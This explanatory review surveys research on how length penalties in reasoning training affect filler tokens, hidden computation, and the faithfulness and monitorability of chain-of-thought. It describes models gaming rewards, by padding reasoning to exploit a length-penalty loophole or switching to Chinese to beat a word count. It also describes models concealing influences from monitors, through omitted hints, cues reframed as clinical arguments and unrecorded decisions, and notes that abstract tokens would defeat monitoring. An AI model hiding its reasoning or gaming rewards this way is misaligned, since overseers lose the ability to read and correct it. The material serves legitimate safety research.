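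The optimiser applied the advantage only to the tokens from "Answer:" onwards. Training could still change how the model processed the filler, because the answer draws on the filler's keys and values. But if a list of animals came before a correct answer, the update did not directly make the model more likely to write animals again. Reinforcement learning normally credits every token the model writes, so it would reinforce useful filler more directly than this experiment did.

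The model nevertheless developed strong preferences for certain types of filler. On multiplication, it settled after about 30 training steps on colours, fruits and the words of the NATO alphabet ("alpha", "bravo"). On arithmetic with several operations, its preferences were still shifting late in training. It also produced types of filler that nobody had shown it, such as lists of cities and shapes.

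These preferences brought little benefit. When the model wrote its own filler on multiplication problems, the share it solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) was 1.07 percentage points higher than when it used none. Accuracy on single attempts hardly improved.

Pass@8 can rise without the model getting better at calculation. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the problems, while another has a 50 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both are right half the time, but pass@8 is 50 per cent for the first and above 99 per cent for the second. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that the model explores several candidate answers while processing the filler. They also note that more variety between attempts would be enough to explain the result, and writing different filler each time could produce that variety.

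The model's preference for a type of filler didn't reliably indicate that the filler helped. Before training, NATO words raised multiplication accuracy by 2.9 points when the prompt had no solved examples. After 114 steps, they lowered it by 1.7 points, even though the model had come to favour them. Counting and rows of dots now helped most, by about 2 points each. Accuracy with no filler and no examples rose from 42.0 to 66.5 per cent over the same training.

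In a larger test of 10,000 problems, the trained model scored 73.19 per cent without filler, 73.62 per cent with random numbers supplied by the researchers, and 73.30 per cent with random numbers it wrote itself. Both gains could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with a true gain of one point, but not three. Before the training, random numbers had added between 1 and 4 points in five sets of runs with ten solved examples. Training seems to have made the model better at multiplication in general, leaving little room for filler to help.

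### Copying filler from a stronger model

Claude Opus 4.5 gains from filler on arithmetic, so Baherwani and colleagues tried to train the same ability into Qwen3-235B. They finetuned it on responses in which Opus 4.5 wrote either a count to 100 or a row of dots before its answer. In some runs they trained it on the whole response, and in others only on the answer. They also tried using only the problems that Opus 4.5 had solved with filler.

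In every version, Qwen3-235B learned to write the filler and got better at arithmetic, but it did just as well when it left the filler out. The researchers had expected this, because whatever Opus 4.5 computes at the filler positions never appears in the tokens that Qwen3-235B copies. Pfau and colleagues' small transformers had failed to learn from dots alone for much the same reason.

Arithmetic was also an unpromising task, since none of the 17 types of filler had helped Qwen3-235B with it before finetuning. Finetuning might have worked better with a model that already gained a little from filler on arithmetic.

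The failure does suggest a commercial reason to develop hidden computation. Competitors can train their own models on a company's published outputs, including any written reasoning, but they can't copy computation that leaves nothing in the text. Baherwani and colleagues list this protection from copying as one incentive for developers.

### A length penalty with a loophole

The same researchers also ran a test with a length penalty. They wanted to know whether Qwen3-235B could work on one problem while writing about another. Each prompt contained two word problems from GSM8K, and the model wrote its reasoning for question 1, its reasoning for question 2, and both answers. Only the answer to question 2 counted towards the reward:

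reward = correct − *L*₂ ÷ (*L*₁ + *L*₂)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer to question 2 and 0 for a wrong one. *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the lengths of the reasoning on questions 1 and 2. If the model could do some of the work for question 2 while writing about question 1, it could shorten *L*₂ and keep more of the reward.

But the penalty depends on the ratio between the two lengths, so the model can also reduce it by writing more about question 1. The table shows the reward for a correct answer.

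| Tokens on question 1 | Tokens on question 2 | Penalty | Reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

To cut the penalty from 0.5 to 0.1, the model can add 800 tokens about question 1 or remove 89 of the 100 tokens it uses to solve question 2. Adding text is much safer because it leaves the working for question 2 intact.

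After the researchers introduced a monitor to the test, the model added text, filling the space for question 1 with long-winded reasoning about that question. To check whether this text helped with question 2, the researchers deleted it. Accuracy on question 2 did not fall, but it did when they deleted the reasoning about question 2 instead.

Deleting the reasoning on question 1 removes both its words and its token positions. If the model had encoded steps for question 2 in those words, or had used those positions for silent computation that its answer needed, accuracy should have dropped. It didn't, so the padding served neither purpose. But if the reasoning on question 2 stayed in place, it might already have contained anything useful that the model had worked out earlier, and the deletion would not have revealed that help.

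The result is weak evidence about whether a length penalty would lead a model to hide its reasoning, because the loophole removed most of the incentive to do so. With 900 tokens on question 1, eliminating the reasoning on question 2 would raise the reward by at most 0.1, so it would be worthwhile only if accuracy fell by less than 10 points. With 9,900 tokens on question 1, accuracy would have to fall by less than 1 point. A stricter test would fix the length of the reasoning on question 1 and subtract a set amount from the reward for each token on question 2, so that padding would not raise the reward.

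A penalty on total length, like Arora and Zanette's, doesn't have this loophole, because it applies to the padding too. The test does confirm that a model will pad its reasoning if padding earns reward, and an exact length target, such as L1-Exact's, can also encourage padding. But the padding in the test still consisted of readable sentences about a real problem.

### Abstract tokens are unreadable but not empty

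In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) train a model to reason in a short sequence of "abstract" tokens instead of ordinary words before it answers. Baherwani and colleagues say the aim is more efficient inference and point out that such training would also defeat chain-of-thought monitoring.

To a monitor reading the text, abstract tokens look as uninformative as a row of dots. But the model chooses its abstract tokens to suit the question, so they can carry intermediate results, as shorthand does. Under a length penalty, this makes them more useful than the same number of filler tokens.

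Filler may also have a commercial advantage when it is supplied in the prompt rather than generated by the model. The speed of processing existing tokens (prefill) depends mostly on how fast the hardware can calculate, while the speed of generating new ones (decode) is usually limited by how fast it can move data from memory. Chips have been improving faster at calculation, so Baherwani and colleagues expect that moving work from decode to prefill could make answers cheaper to serve. The saving depends on how a company runs its models.

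### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Most length penalties apply to ordinary written reasoning, and researchers have mainly used hints to measure how the penalties affect it. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with an added hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should include that reason.

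Arora and Zanette searched models' reasoning for words like "Stanford" and "professor", and reported in 2025 that models trained with their penalty mentioned such hints less often. In early 2026, two researchers tested the same trained models and also trained Qwen3-4B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-8B with the same penalty. They reached the opposite conclusion, that a stronger penalty made the reasoning more faithful.

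Much of the disagreement comes from how "faithful" is defined. In the 2026 study, a language model judged whether the reasoning presented the hint as a reason for the answer. If a model wrote that the professor favours C but that it must think for itself, and then chose C, a keyword search would count this as faithful and the judge would not. The following invented figures show how both conclusions could be true of the same 100 answers that switched to the hinted option.

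| What the reasoning does with the hint | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Relies on it openly | 20 | 35 |
| Mentions it but claims independence | 60 | 25 |
| Doesn't mention it | 20 | 40 |

In this example, mentions of the hint fall from 80 to 60, while open reliance on it rises from 20 to 35. This would make it harder for a monitor to detect that a hint was present, but easier to tell why the model chose its answer.

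The 2026 researchers also got quite different rates depending on whether they put the hint at the start, middle or end of the prompt, and they had to try several positions before they could reproduce Arora and Zanette's figures. With the keyword method and a suitable position, their results agreed with the earlier ones on all but one of the trained models. They ran most of their own tests with the hint in the middle, where it caused the most switched answers. Because only switched answers count, moving the hint also changes which answers researchers compare.

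Shorter answers explain only part of the increase in open reliance. The researchers measured how often the original Qwen3-4B relied openly on a hint at each response length, then applied those rates to the shorter lengths it produced after training. This predicted about 41 per cent of the increase under the strongest penalty, and they found no convincing explanation for the rest. When asked afterwards whether the hint had influenced the answer, the penalized models were also more likely to say that it had, at least where the original reasoning had mentioned the hint.

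Researchers who cut Qwen3-4B's responses to about 15 per cent of their original length found no degenerate text, but they did find shortcuts. When they asked the model to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block, the most compressed version often left out functions that needed no change. A judge reading its chain of thought could not detect the decision to leave them out. When the researchers rearranged the code so that later functions needed editing, the model included them again. The omission was fairly harmless, but it shows that a model can make a choice that affects its output without writing it down.

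### Three kinds of penalty on three models

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, published in October 2026, is the broadest comparison. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B to reason more briefly on about 2,200 competition maths problems. They used ThinkPrune's truncation, L1's length targets, and the Kimi formula, which compares each response with others to the same question. They ran L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made 15 trained versions in all.

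Lewis-Lim and colleagues define faithfulness by whether the reasoning helps someone predict the model's behaviour. For example, a model judges whether a patient has diabetes and explains why. Another model then has to predict its answer for a similar patient, with and without reading the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

score = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

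If the reasoning raises the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, it removes a third of the errors, so its score is 33 per cent. Across seven tasks, the score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 trained versions. The table shows three contrasting cases.

| Model | Training | Cut in length | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Olmo3-7B | L1 | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
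| Qwen3-4B | Kimi formula | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Kimi formula | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

This score should fall if a length penalty pushes the decisive steps out of the text. But it would also fall if the model became less consistent, because an answer that changes between attempts can't be predicted reliably. To separate the two effects, the researchers sampled each answer ten times and calculated how well a perfect predictor could do. In most of the versions where faithfulness fell, inconsistency accounted for more than half of the loss. Changes in the score correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

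Before training, one version of Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for almost everyone else, and its reasoning cited glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes for 91 per cent of the diabetic group, about half of those with slightly raised glucose, and a quarter of those with normal levels. Its reasoning still cited slightly raised glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed that factor reliably. The faithfulness score on this task dropped from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent.

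A smaller part of the loss comes from the reasoning itself. When the second patient was different enough to change the model's answer, reading the reasoning already made the predictors 2 to 3 points worse, and in 10 of the 15 trained versions it made them worse by a further 3 to 8 points. The model may have left out the factors that would have changed its answer, but this test can't show whether it still took them into account without writing them down.

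The researchers then tested monitorability, which is whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can tell that something added to the prompt changed the answer. They scored it from 0 to 1, combining how often the monitor caught a real influence with how often it avoided a false alarm. In tests of sycophancy, the prompt included the user's opinions, and the model might adjust its advice to match them. No trained version scored more than 0.08 below its original model, even with reasoning up to 70 per cent shorter. The shortest reasoning still opened with a summary of the user and related the advice to their views.

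Misleading cues in medical questions, such as a claim that most of the model's colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer, were harder to detect after heavy compression. The detection score fell by 0.1 or less for most trained versions, but by more than 0.2 for all three models with L1's target of 512 tokens. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the short reasoning hid the influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. The monitor classified the reasoning as ignoring the cue in 40 per cent of the model's answers that matched the cue, up from 6 per cent before training. Qwen3-4B more often presented the cue as agreeing with a clinical argument, in 37 per cent of such answers, up from 11 per cent. A keyword search would miss this change because the reasoning still mentions the cue.

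The medical result is hard to reconcile with the 2026 finding that stronger penalties led to more open reliance on hints. Compression alone doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers who found more open reliance shortened Qwen3-4B's maths responses even more. The two teams used different questions, cues and penalties. L1 also puts its token target in the prompt, so the model in the medical test was explicitly told to be brief.

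The length of a model's reasoning doesn't by itself determine how easy it is to monitor. Guan and colleagues found in December 2025 that longer chains were generally easier to monitor. But Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, and scored only 0.49 on the medical cues, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. The loss of monitorability depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on its final length. OpenAI says in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* that it designed its tests to compare models as well as monitors. Running them on one model before and after training with a length penalty would measure the effect of that training more directly than comparing the model's long and short answers.

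Other tests of a single penalty disagree too. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that *Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent effect on monitorability from penalizing word count. The models did learn to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple word count comes out low. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) predicted that length penalties would make models harder to monitor, and confirmed this on toy tasks with a penalty that applied only above a fixed length.

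### No filler yet, in models with little use for it

No paper or system card from 2026 appears to report that a length penalty turned a model's reasoning into filler. The nearest case is the informal account of a model that replaced forbidden names with nicknames or filler tokens, but its training penalized particular words, not length.

Arora and Zanette's results suggest that their models didn't fully replace the missing steps with unwritten computation. Under the strongest length penalty, α = 0.4, a 7-billion-parameter model's average response to a GSM8K problem fell from 1,547 tokens to 133, and its accuracy fell from 92.0 to 83.6 per cent. If the model had done the same work without writing it out, it should have kept more of that accuracy.

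But most of the models in these tests had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the clearest gains from filler are in much larger models. We would therefore expect small models not to use filler even if larger models would learn to.

The training was also short and fairly narrow. The 2026 study of hints trained Qwen3-4B mostly for 100 steps, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Both studies used maths problems, many of which need sequential steps that filler can't supply. Neither tested an agent on a long task with tools, where a model might have many small decisions to make in parallel.

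The stated strength of a penalty can be misleading as well. Many optimisers divide each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Suppose every attempt is correct and the length penalty spreads the rewards evenly between 1 − α and 1. The average is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest answer gets an advantage of

(α/2) ÷ (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

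Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels out the penalty weight α on questions the model always gets right, so a tiny penalty creates as much pressure to be brief as a large one. When Arora and Zanette tried this division with α = 0.05, responses shortened very quickly and accuracy dropped sharply. They left it out of their main experiments, as did the 2026 researchers who used their formula. A company that kept the division could apply much stronger pressure than its value of α suggests.

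Nobody in these studies checked for the kind of filler that a length penalty is most likely to leave behind. When asked for 1 + 1, Arora and Zanette's model at α = 0.4 still wrote that it would start by identifying the two numbers, that both were 1, and that it would next add them. Those words add nothing to the question, yet they remained after the penalty had removed more than a page of text. They may be a leftover habit, or the extra positions may help a little on harder problems. Deleting such sentences and measuring accuracy would help distinguish the two.
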